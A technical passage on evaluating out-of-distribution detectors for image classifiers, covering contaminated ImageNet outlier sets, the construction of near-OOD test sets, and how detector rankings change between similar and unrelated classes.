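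Good resizing also leaves traces of where an image came from. Using large collections of web images, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and took the difference from the original. This residual contains only the distortion from resizing. A ConvNeXt V2 network trained on the residuals identified the source collection 88.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for one trained on the ordinary images. Two other architectures also did better with the residuals. Detectors don't normally receive such residuals, so this shows that the information exists, not that detectors use it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) attributes one inflated detection gain to this kind of cue about the source dataset.

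The smoothness score takes little work to run, and its AUROC belongs in the results next to the detectors'. If the AUROC is far from 50%, the tester should first look for a processing error. If there is none, the AUROC still shows how much of the task can be done without recognizing objects.

### Known classes among the outliers

Many images in the ImageNet outlier sets show ImageNet classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of twelve sets. They counted an image as in-distribution if an object from any of the 1,000 classes was visible, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

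| Outlier set | Contents | Share that is really ID |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | About 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 1,000 classes, chosen by distance in a tree of word meanings | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | Classes chosen in the same way, but closer to ImageNet-1K's | 41.6% |
| COOD | Filtered classes from ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
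| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 50,000 images from 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an earlier edition of ImageNet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 images that a ResNet-50 classified confidently | 20.2% |
| Textures43 | Textures without four overlapping patterns | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5% |

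With 400 images per set, sampling error is about ±4 points for Textures and ±1.5 points for iNaturalist, so it does not explain the large differences in the table.

Some of the overlap is *categorical*, meaning that the outlier class falls under an ImageNet class. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has "hay". The rest is *incidental*, meaning that an image happens to contain an ImageNet object. The "striped" images in Textures often show zebras, and a picture of the sky may contain a plane. Comparing class names can catch categorical overlap, but somebody has to look at the images to find incidental overlap.

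The incidental cases are debatable. One of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. A tester who labels images by their main subject could reasonably want the detector to flag it. But a classifier that predicts "orange" has correctly identified an object in the image, so counting its confidence as an error seems harsh. The published shares include both incidental and categorical overlap, so they are upper estimates for anyone who objects only to the categorical kind.

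### What contamination does to the score

Let c be the share of outliers that are really ID, and A the AUROC on the genuine outliers. If the detector scores the mislabelled images exactly like other ID images, it ranks them correctly only half the time. By the mixture rule,

observed AUROC = (1 − c)A + 0.5c.

With A = 95% and c = 20%, the observed figure is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%. Under the same assumption, a perfect detector would score 1 − c/2, which is 87.2% on Textures and 70.3% on Places.

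Real detectors exceed these limits, which shows that the assumption is too strict. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares results on the full outlier sets with results on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned. A variant of the Mahalanobis detector scores 94.1% on all of Textures and 98.3% on the 288 clean images. For both figures to hold with c = 25.6%, the detector must rank a mislabelled image as more unusual than an ordinary ID image about 82% of the time. This is plausible, since a close-up of a zebra's stripes looks different from a typical ImageNet photo of a zebra.

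The more general formula is therefore (1 − c)A + ca, where a is the AUROC on the mislabelled images. Under this formula, contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose one detector has A = 95% and recognises the known objects, so a = 50%. A weaker detector has A = 92% and misses most of them, so a = 80%. With c = 20%, the better detector scores 86.0% and the weaker one 89.6%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found real examples of this. A vision transformer (ViT), a stronger type of classifier, confidently identified the oranges behind the flying fox, and this counted as a detection error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as correctly flagging the image. Across the whole Species sample, removing the ID images lowered the ViT's false-positive rate by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis detector.

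Mislabelled images can worsen FPR@95 even more than AUROC. Assume again that they score like ID images, and that the detector separates the genuine outliers perfectly. With ID as the positive class, the detector still accepts 95% of the mislabelled images, so its false-positive rate on Species can't go below 0.95 × 57%, or about 54%. With outliers as the positive class and c = 20%, the detector must flag 95% of the outlier set, but genuine outliers make up only 80% of it. To reach 95%, it must also flag three quarters of the mislabelled images, and it will then flag three quarters of the ordinary ID images too.

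Researchers still use these sets, even though the audit is known. Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) point out in *ClusterMine* that four ImageNet outlier sets, including Places, are still widely used as a group. Zhang and colleagues' far group also still includes Textures. For most of the affected sets, a tester can easily run the detector on both the original and Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned sample to see whether the conclusion changes.

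### What far sets are still good for

Recent detectors score close to 100% on several far sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a CLIP-based detector that scores 100.0% on MNIST, 99.97% on SVHN and 99.6% on Textures with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and 99.7% on iNaturalist with ImageNet as the ID set. The best detectors in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reach 99.8% on iNaturalist and 98.8% on OpenImage-O, but only 84.2% on that paper's harder outliers. Much of the remaining gap on Textures comes from contamination, as the cleaned sample shows.

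CLIP's training data may well include plants and house numbers, so the network can already be familiar with such images even when they belong to none of the listed classes. Detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50 still have room to improve. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), MSP averages 85.2% over the three ImageNet far sets.

The same results show why each far set needs its own line in a table. The Mahalanobis detector scores 89.8% on Textures and 63.7% on iNaturalist, while MSP scores 82.4% and 88.4%. Changing the network can also change which of the two sets a detector scores higher on. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* lists ViM with a ResNet-18 at 92.3% on Textures and 77.0% on iNaturalist, but 89.4% and 99.3% with another network.

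A far set is still useful as a minimum requirement because a low score reveals a serious fault, even though a high score proves little. Some detectors that do well on harder tests have such faults. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for them with 17 "unit tests", each made of 400 simple synthetic images, such as plain black frames, in the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and suggested counting a test as failed if the detector also accepted more than 10% of the synthetic ones.

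With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. Pretraining the ConvNeXt on ImageNet-21K didn't help with these three tests. With a pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis detector accepted none of these images, but ViM still accepted all the white ones and 46% of the grey ones. Both detectors did well on natural photographs with the pretrained ViT, but each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 networks examined.

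A covered lens or a broken camera could easily produce such images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because a detector that accepts 20% of plain-coloured images has a serious fault, but that fault would hardly change its average over many outlier classes.

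## Building a test set of new classes that look familiar

A near-OOD test set should show new classes in images that look similar to the training images. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021) state this aim formally in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, where P(y|x) changes while P_te(x) ≈ P_tr(x), so that low-level image statistics stay roughly the same.

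How close a tester gets to this depends on where the images come from. With real photographs there are four common approaches:

| Approach | Example | Outliers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out classes of one dataset | Six CIFAR-10 classes as ID, the other four as outliers | 4 classes | Small problem, new classifier needed |
| Use a sibling dataset | CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier | 100 classes | Few datasets have a sibling |
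| Choose classes by distance in meaning | SSB-hard for ImageNet-1K | 980 classes, 49,000 images | Close classes often contain known objects |
| Pick images by hand | NINCO for ImageNet-1K | 5,879 images | Small, and may differ in source |

### Finding real photographs

Holding out classes changes appearance the least, because the ID images and the outliers come from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues cite Ahmed and Courville (2020) for the view that this suits near-OOD detection well, but object that it shrinks the problem, since a six-class classifier is a poor substitute for one with a thousand classes. The tester also has to train a new classifier without the held-out classes, so the tested model isn't the one anybody plans to deploy.

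The result also depends on which classes the tester holds out. For example, Li and colleagues' network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, could hardly detect dogs as a new class. There are 210 ways to hold out four of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and a score on one split is weak evidence about the others.

Taking the new classes from a second dataset with the same source avoids the retraining. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of a larger collection called Tiny Images, so Zhang and colleagues expect very little covariate shift between them. They also use TinyImageNet as a near-OOD set for CIFAR, although it has a different origin. They count it as near because its pictures show specific objects, as CIFAR's do. They had to remove 1,203 images that overlapped with CIFAR's classes.

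For ImageNet-1K, new classes can come from ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset that supplied its 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21K's roughly 21,000 classes correspond to entries in WordNet, a tree of word meanings in which "ice cream" is below "frozen dessert". SSB-hard takes 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, favouring those close to ImageNet-1K's classes in the tree. The new classes are therefore similar in meaning, and their images come from the same source.

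Choosing close classes also makes mistakes more likely, because pictures of a new class more often contain a known class when the two are closely related. This is part of why Bitterwolf and colleagues found so many known objects in SSB-hard. Distance in the tree is also an unreliable guide to how similar pictures look. Yang and colleagues give the example of "basin", a new class in another benchmark. It is far from the ImageNet-1K class "lakeside" in the tree, but many pictures of the two are impossible to tell apart.

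Bitterwolf and colleagues curated the NINCO images by hand in response to the contamination they found. Yang and colleagues object that hand-picked sets like NINCO and OpenImage-O have few images, few classes or a collection procedure unlike ImageNet's, any of which could introduce hidden differences in appearance. They didn't test NINCO, so the concern is plausible but unconfirmed for that set. They have some evidence for OpenImage-O, where images that ViM flagged and MSP accepted tended to look like textures, and images that only ASH-B flagged tended to contain text.

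### ImageNet-OOD step by step

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to get both a shared source and clean labels. They started from a processed version of ImageNet-21K and narrowed it down in five steps:

1. **Remove the ID classes with their ancestors and descendants.** A picture labelled "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream, which is an ImageNet-1K class. The older set ImageNet-O made the opposite mistake when it included "pastry dough", although "dough" is a known class.
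2. **Remove everything below "organism".** WordNet sorts living things both by biology and by everyday categories, and it doesn't fully connect the two. "Herbivore" is not an ancestor of "cattle" in the tree, for example, so the first step would have kept it. At this point 5,074 candidate classes remained.
3. **Compare sister classes by eye.** Checking every candidate against every ID class would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues looked only at sister classes, which share a direct parent with an ID class. The sisters of "microwave" include the food processor, ice maker, hot plate, coffee maker and oven. This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare, from which they chose 1,000 classes.
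4. **Raise the decision level.** For each ID class, they found where it branches off from other ID classes in the tree and moved its label up to just below that point. They then treated the broader label as the known class and removed candidates that fell under it.
5. **Inspect the closest images.** They took the 1,000 candidate images whose ResNet-50 features were nearest to those of ImageNet validation images, and discarded the images and whole classes that they couldn't tell apart from known ones.

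In cases like the earlier dog-and-vehicle classifier, the fourth step moves "dog" up to a label broad enough to include cats, which removes cats from the test. ImageNet-1K has so many classes that most have a close neighbour in the tree, so their labels probably move up very little.

The finished test set has 637 classes and 31,807 images, about 50 per class. The food processor is the only one of the microwave's five sister classes in the final list. Yang and colleagues report spending 20 hours selecting classes and 6 more on a final review, which is little time for a test set of this size.

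### Violas and aqualungs

One of the cases that Yang and colleagues removed is the viola. It is not among the ImageNet-1K classes, but it looks almost the same as the violin, which is. The viola is larger, but the difference is hard to see unless the two instruments are side by side. People who label photographs therefore mix them up, and a folder of "viola" images is likely to contain violins.

An aqualung is the breathing apparatus that a scuba diver wears, and nearly all the pictures in the "Aqualung" class show a diver wearing one. "Scuba diver" is a known class, so both labels are correct for these pictures, and the overlap is not a labelling mistake. A detector that accepts such a picture is right under any rule that counts a picture as known when it contains a known class.

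Removing the aqualungs therefore corrects an error in the test, but removing the violas makes the test easier, because a viola is a new object that a deployed classifier will call a violin. Yang and colleagues had good reason to leave violas out, since they couldn't trust the labels, but a score on ImageNet-OOD doesn't cover some of the hardest new classes a system could meet.

The aqualung case also shows a weakness in the procedure. The third step needs only 13,831 comparisons because it assumes that classes in distant parts of the tree don't get confused. "Aqualung" and "scuba diver" are far apart in the tree, and only the last step caught them. That step covered the 1,000 closest images out of what must have been tens of thousands, so a few similar cases may have survived.

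The second step also has a drawback. The final list contains no animals, although ImageNet-1K has more than a hundred dog breeds. A few classes of people remain, including nurses and referees. ImageNet-OOD consists mostly of tools, household objects, clothing and food, so it can't show whether a detector notices an unfamiliar breed of dog.

One check suggests that ImageNet-OOD works as intended. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about any class, so a detector using it can separate two sets of images only if they differ in some crude visual way. The detectors scored around 50% on ImageNet-OOD but well away from 50% on blurred and noisy versions of ImageNet pictures. This test has a similar purpose to the smoothness score used to find badly resized images, and is about as easy to run.

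### Outliers from a generator

In Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the approach is to skip the search for photographs and generate near outliers from the training set itself. Their tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other: a generator G that turns random numbers z into images, and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from real ones. They add two terms to the generator's loss:

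loss = GAN loss + λ_p · LPIPS(x, G(z)) − λ_s · MI(G(z)).

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their activations in several layers of a pretrained network. Training lowers this term, so the generated images stay visually close to the real ones.

MI stands for mutual information, and it measures how much several classifiers disagree. If p_t(x) is the probability vector from classifier t, H is entropy and there are T classifiers, then

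MI(x) ≈ H[(1/T) Σ_t p_t(x)] − (1/T) Σ_t H[p_t(x)].

Suppose one classifier is certain that a picture shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each prediction alone has zero entropy, so MI is 0.69. If both classifiers answer 50/50, the average has the same entropy as each prediction, so MI is 0. High MI therefore means that the classifiers are confident about different answers, which Mukhoti and colleagues take as a sign that the picture belongs to none of the known classes. The generator is trained to increase MI.

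They then keep only images with an MI between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for ImageNet. Images below that range look too much like real members of the classes, and images above it no longer resemble the training data. Choosing these limits gives the tester some control over how hard the set is, so an AUROC on it partly depends on them.

### New classes or destroyed objects?

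The generated ImageNet pictures contain patches from the original classes in a strange arrangement, and a person can't recognise them as anything. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think an outlier doesn't have to show a real object, as long as it looks similar to the training data and has a different meaning.

On CIFAR-10, they checked whether the generated images still showed their original classes by asking a group of classifiers to label them. The labels mostly didn't match, which confirms that the class information is gone but doesn't show that a new class has taken its place. A photograph of a dog cut into squares and shuffled could pass the same check, so the images are better described as destroyed objects than as new classes.

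This doesn't matter for detecting failures, since the classifier's answer on a scrambled picture is wrong and should be flagged. But a detector could learn to notice impossible arrangements of parts without getting any better at noticing ordinary violas, because their shape is sensible.

There is some evidence that the generated images have more in common with real new classes than their appearance suggests. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with and without outlier exposure, and tested it on TinyImageNet. The AUROC was 79.5% without outliers, 80.0% with SVHN as the training outliers, 83.1% with CIFAR-10 and 84.4% with the generated images. The order was the same with a larger network.

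Their boldest claim is that networks rank in broadly the same order on generated and natural sets, so a tester might not need a natural outlier set. The results for the four vision transformers in their study are mixed. The table shows AUROCs with the entropy of the softmax output as the score. L marks the larger networks and B the smaller ones, and the number is the image patch size.

| Network | ImageNet vs ImageNet-O | ImageNet vs generated | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs generated |
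|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-16 | 91.36% | 84.70% | 98.70% | 85.93% |
| ViT-L-32 | 90.51% | 81.65% | 98.45% | 85.25% |
| ViT-B-16 | 89.15% | 80.63% | 98.33% | 87.00% |
| ViT-B-32 | 84.94% | 76.98% | 98.10% | 85.33% |

On ImageNet, the networks rank in the same order on the natural and generated sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that ranks third on the natural set ranks first on the generated one, and the second-ranked network drops to last. The scores on the natural set are all so close to 100% that their order may not mean much, although the gaps between them are larger than the variation between training runs.

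Mukhoti and colleagues also tested six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Based on their published figures, the rank correlation between the two sets, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.82 across all ten networks. But it is 0.43 among the convolutional networks and 0 among the transformers. Most of the agreement arises because every transformer beats every convolutional network on both sets, which could be found without a new benchmark.

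The ranking of detectors matters more here than the ranking of networks, and it can also reverse. With a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-100, softmax entropy scores higher than the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 images (79.7% against 77.3%) but lower on the generated images (60.3% against 64.2%). The generated sets are therefore reasonable for telling very different models apart, but much less suitable for choosing between two detectors.

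### Near by content, or near by difficulty

A tester with several outlier sets has to decide which ones count as near. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues decide by content, counting pictures of specific objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, they decide by how hard detectors found each set.

The second rule, used for ImageNet, is circular. If "near" means "the sets on which detectors did badly", then detectors do worse on near-OOD images by definition. The CIFAR rule allows the opposite result, which appears in Zhang and colleagues' own results. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP scores 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, so the unrelated images are harder by this measure, and the ImageNet rule would have swapped the two labels.

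A test set can also be difficult because some of its images are mislabelled, and the rule cannot distinguish a mislabelled known class from a subtle new one. Known objects appear in 41.6% of SSB-hard, which under the simplest assumption about contamination would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 79.2%. MSP averages 85.2% on ImageNet's far sets, so labelling errors alone could have put SSB-hard in the near group.

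The rule still has some merit. It openly sorts test sets by difficulty, and Zhang and colleagues offer "easy" and "hard" as alternative names for the two groups. A benchmark needs sets on which good detectors can still improve, and measuring difficulty is a direct way to find them. The rule also doesn't determine how much performance any one detector loses between the groups, so that loss is still a real result. SSB-hard would belong in the near group by content too, since it shares ImageNet's source and its classes are close in meaning, so only NINCO's placement depends on the scores.

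Readers may take "near" and "far" to mean that somebody measured a distance, and Mukhoti and colleagues complain that every measure of nearness depends on a model. Calling the ImageNet groups "hard" and "easy" would remove most of this problem. The groups can also go out of date. NINCO might be easy for newer detectors, and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O have already moved from near to far between editions of the benchmark.

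### Grading the shift

Some researchers have tried to measure the distance and drop the two groups altogether. Tian and colleagues object that difficulty puts all outliers on a single line, although a picture can differ from the training data in class, in appearance or in both. They build a separate scale for each, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set:

- **Appearance.** They use CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions at graded severities.
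- **Class.** They divide CIFAR-100 into ten groups by how far each class name is from CIFAR-10's class names in a word embedding, which represents words as vectors so that words with related meanings lie close together.

They report that detection gets easier as the distance between the words grows. This result isn't obvious, because the scale uses no images. It also isn't true by definition, since nobody has to run a detector to decide which classes are near. As with WordNet, the weakness is that related words can name things that look nothing alike. "Road" may be close to "automobile" in a word embedding, but a picture of an empty road doesn't look much like a car.

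Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* and reject the yes-or-no label. They compare it to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains of sand can be taken from a heap before it stops being a heap. For example, ImageNet-21K has an "African bush elephant" and ImageNet-1K has an "African elephant", and a photograph of an "athlete" may also show the known class "T-shirt". They prefer to measure how far an image is from the known classes rather than decide where to draw the line.

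Building this test set requires separating what a picture shows (its content) from how it looks (its style). The method starts with CLIP, which maps images and captions to feature vectors in a shared space, and learns a rotation W of that space. After the rotation, the first half of each vector should describe the content and the second half the style.

Text makes the training easy because you can change a caption's content without changing its style, or the other way around. For example, consider the captions "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a sketch of a dog". In the content half, training pulls the two dog captions together and pushes the dog and cat captions apart. In the style half, it pulls the two photo captions together and pushes the photo and sketch captions apart. Since CLIP places images close to their captions, the same rotation should work on images.

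The semantic shift of a test image is the distance from its content half to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, and its covariate shift is the same distance for the style half. Long and colleagues cut each scale into eight levels, which divides ImageNet-21K into 64 subsets, some of them too small to use. They then fit a straight line to each detector's AUROC across the levels. All results use a ResNet-50 classifier:

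| Detector | Change in AUROC per level of semantic shift | Change in AUROC per level of covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | +6.6 points | −2.2 points |
| MSP | +5.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ASH | +5.6 points | −1.7 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.5 points | −2.0 points |
| GradNorm | +1.3 points | −0.6 points |
| RankFeat | +0.8 points | +0.8 points |

Most detectors gain nearly 40 points between the lowest and highest semantic levels. But GradNorm, which uses the gradients an image produces in the network, and RankFeat, which alters the network's features, barely respond to the content. Long and colleagues suspect these two react to low-level features that CLIP doesn't capture.

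They treat a steep semantic slope as a sign of a good detector, which can't be right in general. A detector that flagged every new class perfectly would score 100% at all eight levels and have a slope of zero. The measure makes sense only if the lowest levels are so close to the known classes that a detector *should* fail to separate them. That position is consistent if, as in the paradox of the heap, no sharp line separates known classes from new ones, but a tester looking for new subspecies would reject it. KNN may also rank first partly because the scale, like KNN, measures distances to nearest neighbours among features.

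Yang and colleagues found that appearance can strongly affect detectors, although the table could suggest that it hardly matters. They used their own measure, the distance from a test image to the closest ImageNet-1K image in the features of a network trained on other photographs. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct all reacted more strongly to ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes than to ImageNet-OOD's new classes. For energy, the fitted lines for the two datasets were about 10 points of AUROC apart at zero distance. For MSP, the difference was not statistically significant.

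These results conflict less than they appear to, because Long and colleagues divided the covariate-shift and semantic-shift scales into levels separately. A level on one scale is therefore not the same size as a level on the other. ImageNet-21K also contains few drastic changes of style, so the top covariate level in their table is still fairly mild.

Long and colleagues noticed this limit and used an image generator to make a second set, combining ImageNet-21K's class names with styles such as paper cut-outs. With these stronger styles, the effect of covariate shift reversed for many detectors, and more of it made an image easier to flag. They argue that a mild change of style blurs the content and hides the new class, while a drastic one is unusual enough to trigger the detector by itself. The generated images also raised most detectors' scores at the low semantic levels, which they attribute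 to differences between generated and real pictures.

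## How detector rankings change between unrelated and similar classes

On ImageNet-1K, ViM's AUROC is 7 points higher than MSP's when the outliers are unrelated to the training classes, but 4 points lower when they are similar. Such reversals are common, and they matter to anyone choosing a detector from published results because most outlier sets in the literature are unrelated to the training classes.

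### Near and far scores on one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on equal terms in 2023, putting about 40 methods through the same tests. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results, and for ImageNet-1K they used one pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned each detector on held-out outliers whose classes don't appear in the test. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the outlier sets in each group.

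| Detector | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 88.03 | 90.73 |
| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 87.52 | 91.10 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.44 | 74.25 | 84.20 | 89.72 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 | 90.64 | 92.96 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 88.68 | 93.48 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 87.11 | 90.42 |
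| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 75.27 | 78.49 |

On ImageNet-1K, KNN and ViM beat MSP on the far sets and lose to it on the near ones. ASH is best on both, but its lead over MSP shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.2. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors in the full results, 14 beat MSP on the far sets, and eight of those 14 lose to it on the near sets. Some of these losses are tiny (energy is only 0.13 points behind, on a single network), but a good far score is still weak evidence of a good near score.

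The rankings are quite different on CIFAR-10, where KNN and ViM beat MSP on both groups and ASH is more than 12 points behind MSP on both. ASH's near-OOD lead on ImageNet did not hold when Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 of the ImageNet classes and tested it against the same outlier sets. ASH was 3.8 points ahead of MSP on the far sets but 1.0 point behind on the near sets.

### Do near and far scores rise together?

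Zhang and colleagues plotted detectors' AUROC on similar classes (near-OOD) against their AUROC on unrelated classes (far-OOD) for ImageNet-1K. They found the two roughly proportional, with slower progress on similar classes, and concluded that improving detection of one group is likely to help with the other.

Their published figures support this only in part. Across MSP and the 18 other post-hoc detectors, the correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.90. But four detectors, including the Mahalanobis detector, score well below MSP on both groups, and without them the correlation is about −0.1. Dropping the worst performers would weaken almost any correlation, and 15 detectors is a small sample. Still, the correlation seems to reflect a few detectors that do badly on both groups more than steady progress on both.

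Changing how the network is trained also gives mixed results. Data augmentation trains the classifier on altered copies of its training images. One such method, AugMix, improved MSP, ReAct and ASH on both groups and raised ASH's near score from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best in the benchmark. The other five augmentation methods also raised ASH's near score but lowered its far score. With PixMix, for example, ASH gained 0.8 points on the near sets and lost 3.6 on the far ones.

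Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on example outliers, can favour near sets even more. With the 200-class ImageNet network, it scored 1.5 points above MSP on near outliers and 1.1 below it on far ones. On CIFAR-100, it reached 88.3% on the near sets and 81.4% on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near score to the training outliers' resemblance to TinyImageNet, one of the two near sets.

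### When similar classes are easier to detect

On CIFAR-100, MSP scores higher on near-OOD inputs (80.27%) than on far-OOD inputs (77.76%), so near-OOD isn't always the harder group. Both scores have a standard deviation of less than half a point over three training runs, so the gap is unlikely to be noise. Energy also scores higher on near-OOD, but by less (80.9% against 79.8%). ViM shows the usual pattern, scoring lower on near-OOD (75.0%) than on far-OOD (81.7%).

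A plausible explanation is that MSP detects uncertainty between known classes. CIFAR-100 has many related classes, and a photograph of a similar new animal can split the network's probability between several of them. A house number resembles none of the classes, but the network can still give one of them a high probability. ViM also checks whether the features are unusual, which helps it detect the house number. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

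### A check with cleaner outliers

SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K, contains known objects, which could explain part of the slow progress on near-OOD detection and even some of the reversals. If these objects limit a perfect detector to about 79% on SSB-hard, and NINCO has no such errors, the highest possible average across the two sets is about 90%.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, a far set (90.1% to 84.6%), but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD, the cleaner set of similar-looking new classes (79.5% to 79.8%). ViM's lead over MSP fell from 4.3 points to zero, and maximum logit's fell from 3.3 to 0.7. MSP was still 20 points short of a perfect score on ImageNet-OOD, so the other detectors had room to score higher.

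This makes contamination an unlikely explanation for the whole reversal. It doesn't settle what happens with animals, which ImageNet-OOD leaves out.

ReAct was second best on both ImageNet-1K groups in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, but in Yang and colleagues' tests it scored below MSP on OpenImage-O (82.7%) and did very badly on ImageNet-OOD (63.4%). The choice of outlier sets can't be the only reason, since OpenImage-O is also in Zhang and colleagues' far group. Yang and colleagues averaged over 13 networks and took ReAct's settings from its developers' experiments, and ReAct may not transfer well to some of those networks.

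### Two toy problems and sixteen pairs

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) contains two small examples in which confidence and distance give opposite results. Each has two known classes of points in a plane. The confidence detector is MSP on a linear classifier, and the distance detector measures the distance to the nearest training point.

In the first example, the known classes are clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier draws its boundary between the two clusters. The outliers are on the same side as the second cluster but about three times as far from the boundary, so the classifier assigns them higher confidence than it assigns to any member of that class. MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, and the distance detector gets 100%.

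In the second example, the known points form two widely spaced rings, with a few stray members of one class near (−0.8, −0.8). The outliers lie around (0, 0), between the rings and close to the boundary, so the classifier has low confidence there and MSP gets 100%. But the outliers are only about 1.1 units from the stray points, whereas neighbouring points on the rings are between 1.0 and 1.7 units apart. The distance detector therefore rates many outliers as more familiar than ordinary known points, and it gets 32.5%.

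The second failure is weaker evidence against distance-based detection in general than it seems. Tajwar and colleagues raised the score to 100% by averaging the distances to each class's points and taking the smaller average, because a few stray points hardly affect an average. The first example is more fundamental, since no adjustment to a softmax threshold would fix it.

With real images, Tajwar and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on 16 pairs of an ID set and an outlier set. The Mahalanobis detector beat MSP on 14 of them. Both losses came with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and similar photographs of objects as outliers:

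| Outliers (CIFAR-100 as ID) | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| STL-10 (nearly the same classes as CIFAR-10) | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| SVHN | 80.7% | 88.1% |

The 14 wins are weak evidence of a better detector, because a different choice of pairs could easily have produced a different winner. Six of the 16 pairs use the old resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, whose resizing noise makes outliers easy to spot. Another four use house numbers as the ID set and photographs of objects or faces as outliers, which are far from the training data.

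The reversal doesn't appear in every near pair. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the Mahalanobis detector won by 3 points. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on their CIFAR-10 near group with a smaller network. Their Mahalanobis scores varied by 2.4 points between training runs, so differences of this size on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret without several runs.

### Why distance favours unrelated images

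A distance detector adds up deviations over all directions in feature space, and most of those directions may have little to do with class. For example, suppose feature space has 501 independent directions, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and only one of them distinguishes the classes. The squared distance from a familiar image to its class mean then averages about 501, with a standard deviation of about 32.

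Suppose images from a new class differ from familiar ones only by a shift of 5 units in the one useful direction. The shift adds 5² = 25 to the squared distance, which is less than its normal variation between familiar images. The AUROC is about 71%, even though using the useful direction alone would give almost 100%.

An unrelated image can differ slightly in every direction. A shift of half a unit in each of the other 500 directions adds 500 × 0.25 = 125 to the squared distance, and the AUROC is about 99%. The detector does far better on the unrelated image than on a similar one, without using any information about the unrelated image's class.

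Ren and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training images, ignoring their classes, and subtract the distance to it from the usual distance. In directions where all classes have the same mean and spread, the two distances are equal and cancel out. In the example above, this removes the 500 useless directions and leaves the useful one.

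Zhang and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. On ImageNet-1K, the correction raised the Mahalanobis detector's near score from 55.4% to 77.0%, slightly above MSP's, and its far score from 74.3% to 86.4%. Near scores gained more than far scores on all four of their benchmarks. But in the simple example, the corrected detector would miss the unrelated image entirely. The real far scores rose, so real unrelated images must also differ in directions that separate the classes.

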